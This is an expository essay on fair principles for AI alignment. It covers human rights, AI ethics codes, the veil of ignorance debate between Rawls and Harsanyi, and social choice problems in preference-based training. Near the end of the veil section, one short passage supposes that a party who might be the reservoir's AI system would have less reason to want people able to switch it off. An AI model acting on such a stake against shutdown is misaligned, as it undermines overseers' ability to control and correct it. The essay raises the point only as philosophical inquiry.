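Human rights law deals mainly with what states owe to the people they govern. Prabhakaran and colleagues report Shue's view that a person with a right can demand that society guarantee she can actually enjoy a good, protected against *standard threats*. A state can guarantee this because it can pass laws, raise taxes and run courts. The planning system can only choose a route for the clinic. If it sends the clinic to the town, the villagers may have a complaint against the state for owning only one clinic, but it does not follow that the system has violated their right to health care.

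The threats that count as standard can change. Donnelly uses Shue's idea to explain how human rights arose when markets and states brought new dangers. Gabriel infers that digital technologies could create new standard threats, and that people may then be owed protections they have never claimed against a state. For instance, the planning system might infer from a villager's prescriptions that she has HIV, and reveal this by scheduling a specialist to visit her house. A designer who only copied existing rights against the state might miss this danger.

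Two ideas help extend human rights from states to machines. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that companies have human rights responsibilities too. Under the United Nations' 2011 guiding principles on business, a company should identify, prevent and mitigate the risks it creates, so a developer could be responsible for a system even if the system itself has no duties. Reeves (2015), in *Standard Threats*, argues that human rights mostly protect people from having risks imposed on them, rather than from harm itself. This view suits a planning system better, because such a system must choose before anyone knows who will be harmed, though someone still has to decide how much risk is too much.

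Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, go furthest towards a working design. They would have AI respect only negative rights, beginning with widely accepted ones such as the right to life, and leave positive rights to the state. An international convention would list the rights, and a court-like body would decide which actions violated them. Engineers would train the AI to predict the body's rulings, so that it could discard any plan it expected the body to rule against. The body would hear only a small minority of cases, but its rulings would serve as the correct answers for training.

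This gives vague words a definite meaning, because a violation is whatever the court would call one. It also fits Gabriel's minimalist aim of avoiding unsafe outcomes. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept that the system would have to get its positive goals from elsewhere, perhaps from its user's intentions. They also assume that future systems will be very good at predicting the effects of their actions.

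The harder problem is whether countries would accept the court's verdicts. Nearly all of them endorse a right to life, but they disagree about whether it rules out abortion or the death penalty. A court that ruled on these questions would go beyond the consensus that justified choosing negative rights. If it avoided them, the AI would have no guidance in some of the most serious cases.

### Agreement among AI ethics codes

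Gabriel also considers the principles that companies, governments and other bodies have published specifically for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 such documents and recorded the principles in each. No principle appeared in all of them, but five appeared in more than half. The researchers found disagreement about what each of the five required.

| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | What the writers disagreed about |
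|---|---:|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Whether to disclose source code, uses of data, limitations or something else |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Whether to concentrate on bias, access to AI, or the right to challenge a decision |
| Avoiding harm | 60 | Whether to avoid harm at all costs or weigh it against benefits |
| Responsibility | 60 | Whether developers, institutions or even the AI should answer for its decisions |
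| Privacy | 47 | Whether to rely on technical safeguards, more research or new laws |

The writers also disagreed about why the principles matter. Gabriel rightly does not count this against an overlapping consensus, in which people are expected to support the same principles for different reasons. He worries more about disagreement over what the principles mean, whom they bind and how to apply them.

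Principles can also conflict. To plan fairly for the mountain villages, the ministry's system may need more data about people who have rarely seen a doctor, but protecting their privacy may require collecting less. Jobin and colleagues found the same tension between calls for larger, more diverse datasets and calls to give individuals more control over their data. The documents did not make clear which principle should come first.

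The 84 documents also did not represent the world. The United States produced 20 and the United Kingdom 14, while no African or South American country produced one of its own. Central Asia was poorly represented, and the list contains no document from a Chinese issuer. The search method partly explains this. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, the researchers included only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. The survey therefore did not measure agreement among documents in Chinese, Arabic or Spanish.

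Gabriel also worries that private companies wrote the largest share of the documents. They wrote 19, one more than government agencies did. Counting business alliances with the companies and international bodies with the agencies, there are 23 private documents and 26 public ones. A better reason for concern is that most people affected by AI belong to neither group of authors.

### Mittelstadt's objection

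In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt (2019) argues that this agreement hides conflict. Philosophers call "fairness" and "dignity" essentially contested concepts, because people with different political beliefs can reasonably interpret them in conflicting ways. People discover their disagreement only when they try to put the principle into practice. The mayor of the town and a teacher in the villages can both sign a statement that AI should be fair, and then quarrel about where the clinic should go.

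Mittelstadt adds that agreement on a principle does not justify the rules people derive from it. Designers have to turn "be fair" into a more specific norm, such as "give priority to people without a doctor", and then into an instruction the system can follow. Each step involves a choice that needs its own justification. Even if the mayor and the teacher both accept fairness, their agreement gives the mayor no reason to accept the norm that sends the clinic to the villages.

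He compares AI with medicine, where broad principles have had more success. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, and they have licensing boards, ethics committees and a long record of difficult cases to help them apply their principles. AI developers come from many backgrounds, and those in companies owe their main duties to shareholders. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) reports that many AI ethicists now also regard a focus on high-level principles as insufficient at best.

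This objection applies less to human rights than to the codes, because courts have spent decades deciding what particular rights require. Bajgar and Horenovsky would replace many of the codes' principles with human rights, partly because rights form a more consistent and complete framework. But Donnelly notes that outside Europe, international human rights bodies mostly monitor governments and cannot compel them. National courts and officials do most of the interpreting, so the same right can mean different things in different countries.

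In 2020 Gabriel concluded that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI might be premature, because the codes were neither concrete nor inclusive enough.

### International agreement since then

Governments have since signed more statements, and some are more inclusive than the codes. In 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It is based on human rights and contains at least one specific demand, that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China adopted it, even though the Chinese government watches its citizens on a very large scale. Either the government understands "mass surveillance" differently from its critics or it does not feel bound by a recommendation that no court enforces. The United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021. It rejoined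 in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Within weeks of the 2019 adoption, the G20 countries took up much of the text, including a line that those who build and run AI should respect human rights and democratic values. The G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Their governments can hardly mean the same thing by "democratic values" as those of Canada and Germany, so on this point the members agreed only on the wording.

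The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, joining the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The treaty has more content than the other texts because it obliges states to assess AI's risks to human rights and to give people ways to complain. But the signatories gained legal force by accepting a smaller membership and broad exceptions. China has not signed, and the treaty exempts national security and lets each state choose how to deal with private companies.

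At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, even though the wording was general. That August the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, with the dialogue's first meetings scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. It asked the panel for evidence that would inform policy without prescribing it. Governments can take part in the panel and the dialogue without accepting a common principle.

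There is real agreement that AI should not violate human rights, and most governments would at least say they agree on what that means for extreme acts such as torture. For ordinary decisions, the agreement is mostly on wording. The health ministry could send its clinic to the town or to the villages and defend either choice by citing the same international statements on fairness.

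## Second route: principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance

Gabriel's second route is to identify the principles for AI that people would choose if nobody could tailor the choice to their own advantage. It does not depend on existing agreement.

Suppose four farms in a valley share one reservoir. They harvest 10, 20, 40 and 80 tonnes of grain a year, and the valley's council wants an AI system to decide how much water each farm gets. The owner of the largest farm thinks the system should send water wherever it adds the most grain. The owner of the smallest thinks it should help the poorest farms first. Both call their rule fair. On Gabriel's second route, the council would ask which rule the owners would choose if none of them knew which farm was theirs.

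### How an imagined choice could make a principle fair

People can agree to an unfair rule. A small farmer, for example, might accept a large farmer's rule because she owes him money. *A Theory of Justice* makes a similar point about hostile groups, which may settle into a stable balance because each thinks any change would be worse. Rawls designed the original position to keep bargaining power and luck out of the agreement. He argued that if the conditions of the choice are fair to everyone, the resulting principles are fair too, whatever they turn out to be. He called this pure procedural justice. A lottery works the same way, since only a fair draw can determine who ought to win.

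Anyone can reason as the parties would by ignoring the facts that the veil hides, so the meeting doesn't have to take place. Rawls wanted this reasoning to be as rigorous as geometry and admitted that his own fell far short. He also simplified the task by giving the parties a short list of traditional theories of justice, which they compare in pairs until they agree unanimously on the best. He found this unsatisfactory because the list might omit a better theory, just as the council might omit a better rule if it offered the farmers only two.

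### What the parties know when the subject is AI

Gabriel uses Rawls's full veil, so the parties don't know their position in society or their own moral beliefs, though they do know that they are people with aspirations and lives to lead. They also need to know what kind of technology they are choosing principles for, but in 2020 Gabriel thought it was too soon to say which forms of advanced AI people would build. He described three possibilities: a personal assistant, a service that a company owns and sells to consumers, and a system with a public function in education, health care or welfare. These systems could also differ in how much they find their own solutions to problems.

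Gabriel expects the parties to choose different principles for different kinds of AI, just as people expect different things of individuals, companies and states. In the valley, the parties might let a farmer's personal assistant put her harvest first, since each of them would want an assistant on their own side. They would not let the reservoir's system favour her. A company that advised all four farms might be free to charge more for better advice, but not to sell one farm's plans to another. Gabriel considers this flexibility a strength of the method. Today one language model can do all three jobs, so the parties would probably have to write their principles for uses of AI rather than for particular models.

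The veil hides facts from the people who choose the principles, but the machine that follows those principles may need those facts. A system can't help the poorest farms first unless it knows which farms are poorest. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) describes a medical algorithm that picked out high-risk patients for extra care without seeing their race. It used past spending as a measure of health. Because Black patients had worse access to care, less had been spent on them, and the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. Blinding can also distort predictions of reoffending. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex tends to overstate their risk.

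### The principles Gabriel expects

Gabriel suggests four principles that the parties might choose for a wide range of AI systems. They would probably want AI to be safe, with a low risk of accidents and misuse, and would probably forbid actions that benefit nobody. He suggests "somewhat more tentatively" that they might want opportunities for human control, partly for safety and partly because they value their own freedom. Finally, since they do not know how rich they are, they might oppose large gaps between the people who gain from AI and the people who lose out.

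People hardly need the veil to agree on safety, since every farmer in the valley wants the system not to burst the dam, even those who know which farm they own. The ban on actions that benefit nobody is very weak, because almost every misuse benefits somebody. If the system floods one field, the farmer next door may sell his grain for more. The veil matters more for human control. A farmer whom the system favours might happily leave it alone, but one who does not know whether it will favour her has a reason to want a way to overrule it. The principle does not specify whether each farmer or the council should have that control.

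The veil matters most for the distribution of benefits. Gabriel thinks ignorance would move the parties towards egalitarian or prioritarian principles. Egalitarians object to the gap between rich and poor, while prioritarians give more weight to gains for the badly off, however well others are doing. In the strong version Gabriel mentions, AI must bring the greatest benefit to the least well-off. If this standard applied worldwide, AI would have to benefit the world's poorest people to count as aligned. A system that doubled all four harvests in the valley could fail if it did nothing for poorer farmers abroad. This goes further than Rawls, who declined in *The Law of Peoples* to extend the difference principle to relations between societies.

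### Rawls and Harsanyi on playing safe

People behind a veil might not put the worst-off first. Suppose the council offers the farmers two policies. Policy P helps the poorest farms first, and policy M sends water wherever it adds the most grain. Each farmer has an equal chance of owning any of the four farms.

| Harvest in tonnes | Farm 1 | Farm 2 | Farm 3 | Farm 4 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
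| Without AI | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 37.5 | 10 |
| Policy P | 25 | 25 | 40 | 80 | 42.5 | 25 |
| Policy M | 10 | 20 | 50 | 110 | 47.5 | 10 |

Maximin picks P, because its lowest harvest is 25 tonnes rather than 10. A farmer who wants the highest average harvest picks M.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued for an average, though of utility rather than of goods such as grain. On his account, someone makes a moral judgement about a society of *n* people when she judges it as if she had the same chance, 1/*n*, of taking each person's place. If she is rational, she maximises her expected utility, which is then

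(*u<sub>1</sub>* + *u<sub>2</sub>* + … + *u<sub>n</sub>*) / *n*

where *u<sub>i</sub>* is the utility of person *i*, measured by that person's own tastes. This is the average utility of the society.

Harsanyi thought maximin absurd as a rule for choosing, because someone who always followed it could never cross a street, since a car might hit them. He imagined someone in New York with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago. She would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, she should stay in New York, however small the risk of a crash and however good the Chicago job.

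Rawls agreed that people should not normally choose by maximin. Course notes in Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2021* (2021) explain that he thought three features of the original position made it an exception: the parties cannot estimate how likely they are to end up in each social position, they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and the other options include outcomes they could not accept. The notes also describe his case for the last two features as brief and hesitant, considering how much depends on them.

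In the valley, those two features depend on how well a family can live on a given harvest. If a family can live on 25 tonnes but goes hungry on 10, a farmer has good reason to avoid the risk of a small harvest. If 10 tonnes already makes a comfortable living, policy P gives up an average of 5 tonnes per farm to protect people who are in no danger.

The remaining feature is the lack of probabilities, and Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using them. Someone who chooses to receive $100 if a candidate wins an election, rather than $100 if he loses, shows that she considers a win at least as likely as a loss. Harsanyi argued that a person who follows maximin acts as if she were almost certain to end up worst off. Suppose a farmer cares only about tonnes and thinks she is equally likely to own any of the three larger farms. She would prefer P only if she put her chance of owning the smallest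 farm above about 44 per cent, whereas it would be 25 per cent if all four farms were equally likely.

Harsanyi also thought that assigning equal chances expressed a moral principle, because it gives everyone's interests the same weight. Rawls had argued that a party could justify a cautious choice more easily to her descendants. Harsanyi thought it would be harder to justify, since every descendant except the worst-off could complain that she had given one person's interests undue priority.

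Yet Harsanyi's own method can favour P. An extra tonne usually matters more to a family with 10 tonnes than to a family with 80. If utility is the square root of the harvest, the average utility is about 6.32 under P and 6.30 under M, so expected utility narrowly favours P. A farmer who chooses P may therefore be maximising expected utility rather than using maximin. A farmer maximising expected utility would switch to M if its largest harvest were 112 tonnes instead of 110, while a farmer using maximin would stay with P however large that harvest became. So an experiment in which people behind a veil choose to help the worst-off does not show that they reason by maximin.

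Rawls objected that utilities inferred from people's choices between risks mostly show how people feel about gambling and have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that these utilities show how much people want things. On his view, someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must attach unusual importance to having $1,000. But a farmer might choose P because hunger would be terrible or because she dislikes taking risks, and we can't tell which from her choice alone.

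Harsanyi and Rawls also disagreed about where priority for the worst-off applies. Harsanyi described a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle gives the drug to the patient with cancer. Rawls answered that he had not meant maximin for small-scale decisions such as a doctor's. Harsanyi thought this a poor defence, because a health service faces the same choice when it allocates care to hundreds of thousands of people. AI systems strengthen his point. A system that ranks hospital patients deals with them one at a time but applies the same rule to all of them, so its designers are setting a large-scale policy.

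In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) also insisted that maximin as a standard of fair distribution is very different from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. He wanted to defend the standard without relying on the rule. If he succeeded, P could be the fairer policy even though a farmer who treated her choice as a gamble would prefer M. The case for P would then have to rest on something other than caution, such as the reciprocity Rawls appealed to in his final statement.

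The dispute is therefore about morality as much as about rational choice. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi built different moral ideals into their models. Rawls's parties, who have no probabilities, represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's equal chances represent an impersonal concern for everyone. Rawls suspected that for every traditional theory of justice, there is a version of the initial situation in which the parties would choose it. If so, the council's decision about whether to tell the farmers their chances may largely settle the choice between P and M.

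Some principles fall between maximin and the plain average. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds the argument for maximin unconvincing, but also notes that simple addition is only one of many ways of combining people's gains. Gabriel's cautious claim that the parties would move towards helping the worst-off can be true whichever side is right, because even Harsanyi's method favours the hungry when food matters most to them. The strong, worldwide version of the claim needs further argument.

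### Whether a hypothetical agreement binds anyone

Suppose the council adopts P. The largest farmer harvests 80 tonnes instead of the 110 he would have had under M. The council tells him that he would have agreed to P behind the veil, and he replies that he never agreed to anything.

Dworkin defended this kind of reply in *The Original Position*. He wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". In his example, he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know its value, but on Tuesday he learned it was worth much more. It would not be fair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. The largest farmer is in a similar position because the council wants to hold him to a choice he would have made only before he knew which farm he owned.

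Dworkin thought imagined agreements were better used to point out that a solution is fair. Suppose two people are playing poker and discover that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. It makes sense to tell him that, before the game, he would have agreed to abandon the hand in this situation. That imagined agreement does not bind him, but it highlights how fair the solution is, since only someone with a winning hand would object.

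Rawls could accept much of this. He relied on convictions that people already hold, and in a passage Dworkin quotes he adds that philosophical reflection might persuade people who do not hold them. *A Theory of Justice* also says that people have a duty to support just institutions whether or not they have consented to them. The council should therefore tell the largest farmer that good land is a matter of luck, and that he would not insist on M if he owned a smaller farm. He may still disagree and say that he or his grandparents worked for the land. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick would have defended him in the same way. The council would then have to argue about property, and the veil could not settle that argument, because hiding who owns what already treats ownership as irrelevant.

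Dworkin also pointed out that if M is obviously unfair, the council can reject it without a veil. If M is not obviously unfair, hiding the farmers' identities does more than remove unfair options. It also changes which policy is in each farmer's interest, and that change needs a justification. But Dworkin did not reject all hypothetical reasoning. He used it in his own theory of justice, as Clayton (2015) observes in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*.

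The second route can give people reasons to accept a principle but cannot show that they have accepted it. Gabriel thinks AI systems that make decisions for a whole country or the world may also need people's actual endorsement.

### Choosing without moral beliefs

Some critics doubt that the parties could choose anything sensible. Davies, in *John Rawls and the “Veil of Ignorance”*, discusses communitarian philosophers such as Charles Taylor, Michael Walzer and Alasdair MacIntyre, who argue that people are born into families, cultures and religions that shape their lives even if they later leave. A party who knows nothing of these attachments has few features of her own, and the communitarians think her agreement ignores much that matters.

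Davies considers part of this criticism unfair, because Rawls did not think real people were like the parties. Rawls wanted a neutral way to decide between groups with different values. The parties also have a basis for choosing, because they know they want primary goods such as liberties and income. For example, a farmer who does not know her religion can still prefer a larger harvest to a smaller one.

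She can also prepare for beliefs she might turn out to have. Suppose one family in the valley thinks it wrong to let a machine decide when to sow. A party who might belong to that family has reason to demand the right to refuse the system's advice without losing her share of water. This fits Gabriel's principle of human control quite well. Davies also suggests that a rational party might want to give special weight to her society's shared values while protecting people who dissent from them.

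The reply works less well when people disagree about more than how to live their own lives. Parents may ask whether an AI health service should advise their teenage daughter about abortion. The answer depends partly on whether a fetus has the moral standing of a person, and parties without moral beliefs cannot decide that. A longer list of primary goods would not help them. They could choose a procedure for settling such questions, perhaps a vote, but then they would be leaving the decision to others.

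Harsanyi's thinner veil gives a chooser more information than Rawls's does. To judge whether a fish-rich diet is fair to the students in a dormitory, for example, she considers whether *they* like fish. But she then also knows people's prejudices, which Rawls had good reason to hide.

### Who stands behind the veil

The farmers' choice may affect others who have no say in it. Suppose policy M drains the reservoir so fast that later generations in the valley will have little water. If the parties represent only the four living farmers, they have no direct reason to object to it.

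Harsanyi pointed out that technical progress will probably make later generations richer, so Rawls's difference principle would forbid the present generation to save for them. Rawls avoided this result by assuming that the parties behind the veil care about their descendants, though he otherwise treated them as self-interested. Harsanyi called this assumption ad hoc. He admitted that utilitarianism, as usually understood, demanded far too much saving, sometimes more than half of national income, but he thought more realistic estimates of what later generations would gain could solve that problem.

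Gabriel observes that people alive today may care enough about their near descendants to protect them, but probably care less about people in the distant future. He thinks it is better to start from the idea that future people matter in their own right. The council could do this by not telling the parties which generation they belong to, so that anyone who chose to empty the reservoir would risk belonging to a generation left without water. But the council's decisions may also affect how many people are born in the valley. Somebody would have to decide whether the parties represent everyone who might exist or only those who will.

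Animals could be included even though they can't bargain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the parties as agents or trustees who act for others, and a trustee could act for a cow as well as for a child. She would want the cow to have food, space and freedom from pain, since income and the right to vote would be no use to it. The worst-off creature in the valley might be a hen in a tiny cage, and if the trustee also followed maximin, the system would have to help the hen before it helped any farmer. Rawls avoided such conclusions by leaving animals outside his theory of justice, although he thought it wrong to be cruel to them.

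These extensions are possible, but the veil provides no basis for deciding whether to make them. Someone must decide whose interests count before the parties can choose principles. Reasonable people disagree about this moral decision, so it raises the problem of value imposition again.

The same question could arise about AI systems if they have interests of their own. Gabriel's parties value human control partly because they know they are people. A party who might turn out to be the AI system that runs the reservoir would have less reason to want the farmers to be able to switch that system off.

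## Third route: combining people's views by social choice or democratic vote

In Gabriel's third route, a developer asks people what they think, accepts that they disagree, and looks for a fair way to combine their answers.

Suppose a school district gives its pupils an AI assistant and has to decide what it should do when a fifteen-year-old asks about contraception. The residents are considering three policies:

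- **A:** the assistant answers the question fully.
- **B:** it answers, and urges the pupil to talk to a parent.
- **C:** it does not answer, and sends the pupil to the school nurse.

### Adding up preferences or voting on principles

Gabriel distinguishes two versions of this route. In the *aggregationist* version, the assistant would keep collecting data about the residents' ethical preferences and combine them again each time it had to act. In the *democratic* version, the residents would choose the assistant's principles by discussion and voting, and it would follow them until the residents changed them.

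Gabriel prefers democratic voting to social choice. He accepts that designers could improve social choice by adding a principle of equity or by counting only people's ethical preferences. But one person's preferences often contradict each other. For example, a resident may approve of policy A when a survey describes it as giving pupils medical facts, and disapprove when the survey describes it as letting a machine teach children about sex. Gabriel also mentions mathematical results that limit any method of combining rankings, but these affect voting too, so he needs other reasons to prefer it.

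One reason to use a vote is that groups may decide better than individuals. The classic argument for this is a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of picking the better of two options, a majority vote among five people has a 68 per cent chance of picking it, and a vote among 101 has about a 98 per cent chance. But if each voter has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the number of voters grows. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect voting to correct the widespread moral error that worries Gabriel.

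Voting also expresses equality, because each person has one vote, and autonomy, because more people end up living under rules they chose. Finally, it can give a decision legitimacy. Unlike the veil, a vote can show that people have actually accepted a principle, and Gabriel thinks this makes the principle binding in a way it otherwise would not be. A resident who voted against the result in the district's vote has not endorsed the principle, so whether it binds her depends on her equal part in the procedure and on whether she has reason to accept that procedure.

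Residents can't vote on everything an assistant does. Gabriel borrows Mahendra Prasad's idea that an AI system should have tiers of authority. People could delegate the rules for low-level tasks, but the system's "constitution", which sets its basic goals, behaviour and internal governance, would need stronger endorsement. Gabriel compares this to the structure of a corporation. In the district, residents might vote that the assistant must tell pupils the truth about their health, and leave the wording of its answers to the software. But it is hard to say where the lower tier begins, because policies A and B may differ by a single sentence that some parents care about more than anything else the assistant says.

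### When majorities run in a circle

Suppose the residents fall into three groups of equal size.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Group 2 wants parents involved, and would rather the assistant say nothing than answer without mentioning them. Group 3 thinks the nurse should handle the question, but that if the assistant does answer, it shouldn't lecture. Each ranking makes sense, but two-thirds of the residents prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

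Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Whichever policy the district adopts, two-thirds of the residents prefer one particular alternative, so the argument from autonomy does not favour any of the three. If the residents vote on two policies at a time, whoever sets the order decides the result. If they vote on A and B first, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B and C, A wins overall, and if they start with A and C, B wins.

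Reasonable rules can also disagree when there is no cycle. Suppose three of the school board's five members rank A over B over C, and the other two rank B over C over A. A majority prefers A to both B and C. But B wins under the Borda count, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. It gives a policy 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each third place, so B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2.

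| Policy | Points from three members | Points from two members | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B wins, though either result is defensible. A majority supports A, but two members rank it last, and nobody ranks B last. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which three well-known voting methods choose three different winners.

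### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule of a certain kind avoids all such problems. His theorem concerns rules that take a ranking of three or more options from each member of a finite group and produce one collective ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
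- **Ordering:** the collective ranking compares every pair of options and is transitive. If it places A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it places A at least as high as C.
- **Pareto:** if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking places A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B.
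- **No dictator:** there is no single person whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others think.

Majority voting on each pair meets every condition except ordering, which fails when the majorities form a cycle. The Borda count meets every condition except independence. If the board drops C from its list, A beats B by three votes to two, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

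The theorem leaves several ways to combine people's views. It does not apply to a choice between two options, where majority rule meets all the conditions, or to methods that use information about how strongly people feel, although these methods need some way to compare strength of feeling between people. Many non-dictatorial rules are also available to anyone who will give up one of the other conditions. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual lesson is to weaken the independence condition.

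Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets people train AI through feedback while treating them equally. This is correct if it means that several rules treat people equally but can produce different results, so somebody has to choose between them. It is mistaken if it means that no rule treats people equally, because under the Borda count two voters can swap ballots without changing the result. Either way, there is a good case for Mishra's proposal that developers publish the rule they use.

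### Human feedback as a voting rule

Many developers already combine people's views when they train AI, usually without describing it as voting. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people look at pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A program called a reward model learns to give each answer a score, and the developer then trains the AI system to produce answers with high scores. The usual reward model assumes that each answer *a* has a single utility *u*(*a*), and that a person will prefer *a* to *b* with probability

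*e*<sup>*u*(*a*)</sup> / (*e*<sup>*u*(*a*)</sup> + *e*<sup>*u*(*b*)</sup>)

This treats disagreement as noise around a shared judgement. If people disagree because they hold different values, the fitted scores are a compromise between them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this compromise ranks answers by Borda count, which here means each answer's average chance of being preferred to another. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model completely free to give each answer its own score.

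Suppose each of the five board members compares every pair of policies, so that each policy is in ten comparisons. B wins 7, A wins 6 and C wins 2, the same numbers as before, so the reward model scores B above A. The best-fitting utilities imply that about 58 per cent of the members prefer B to A, but only 40 per cent do. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) presents the same pattern of votes in an example about favourite colours and describes the result as counterintuitive.

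The Borda count is easier to defend if one wants a compromise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that it favours answers many people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and others hate. Critics reply that this produces bland answers. Halpern and colleagues also point out that many developers first replace split votes on a pair with the majority's choice. In theory this changes the voting rule to one that counts how many pairwise majorities each answer wins, and under that rule the board's winner is A. Developers who see this step as data cleaning may therefore be changing whose view prevails.

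A majority can also outweigh a minority with much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on getting into college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain a little convenience, while poorer students lose information that could determine whether they can afford college. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this loss of rare but important preferences "minority erasure".

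The comparisons show which answer each person prefers but not how much, so they may not be enough to identify the answer with the greatest total benefit. Giving more weight to strong feelings would help the students who need the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could also favour people with dangerous and extreme preferences.

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training objectives that correspond to different classical voting rules, so that developers could choose a rule deliberately and state which one they chose.

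### New failures and partial repairs

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, which can distort a Borda count. Suppose the board also considers A′, a slightly clumsier wording of A that every member ranks just below A. With four options the points run from 3 to 0, and A gets 11, B gets 9, A′ gets 6 and C gets 4. A now beats B only because A′ was added. Halpern and colleagues report a fix that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. But a designer then has to decide which answers count as similar, and A and B may themselves differ by one sentence.

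A reward model can even rank one answer below another when everyone in the group prefers it. Halpern and colleagues report a 2024 proof of this for simple reward models, which score an answer by adding up weighted features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the result to more flexible models, including small neural networks. It illustrates the cause with one person, three answers and a limit on the size of the weights. Suppose the person cares a great deal about tact and a little about detail. The first answer is far more detailed than the second. The third is slightly more tactful than the second and slightly less detailed, so she prefers it to the second. The model gives nearly all its weight to detail, because the answers differ most in detail, and ranks the third answer last.

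Disagreement among several people can limit the weights in a similar way. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a better choice of comparisons prevents the failure for simple reward models under idealised conditions. These proofs show that the failure is possible, but they do not measure how often it happens in real chatbots. Hollender and Kraiczy focus mainly on training with written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and treat each principle as a voter. Developers who replace people's votes with a list of principles therefore still need a fair way to combine those principles.

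People who understand a rule can also exploit it by misreporting their views. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating an answer from 0 to 10. One gives her honest rating of 3 and the others each give a 6, so the average is 5. If she reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what she wants. The median would remove this incentive, because it stays at 6 either way. For choices among several options, though, every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonesty.

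Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe ways around this, assuming that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. People could vote separately on each two-way choice the system will face, or the designers could use a *random dictatorship*, which picks one person by lot and follows that person's preferences. A single model can reproduce the average effect of this lottery.

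Another kind of lottery, the *maximal lottery*, deals with cycles by picking answers at random, with probabilities set so that no other answer or mixture of answers would beat it on average in majority comparisons. In the district's cycle, it would use each policy a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, if each person's choices follow the probability formula above, this lottery has the best worst-case guarantee for total welfare among rules that use only anonymous comparisons. But pupils who ask the same question would get different treatment by chance. And when one policy beats every other, as A does on the board, the lottery always picks it and gives the minority nothing.

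### What has to be settled before anyone votes

Gabriel cites Seth Baum's objection that social choice cannot settle questions of standing (whose views count), measurement (how to identify those views) and aggregation (how to combine them). Someone has to answer these questions before a vote can be held.

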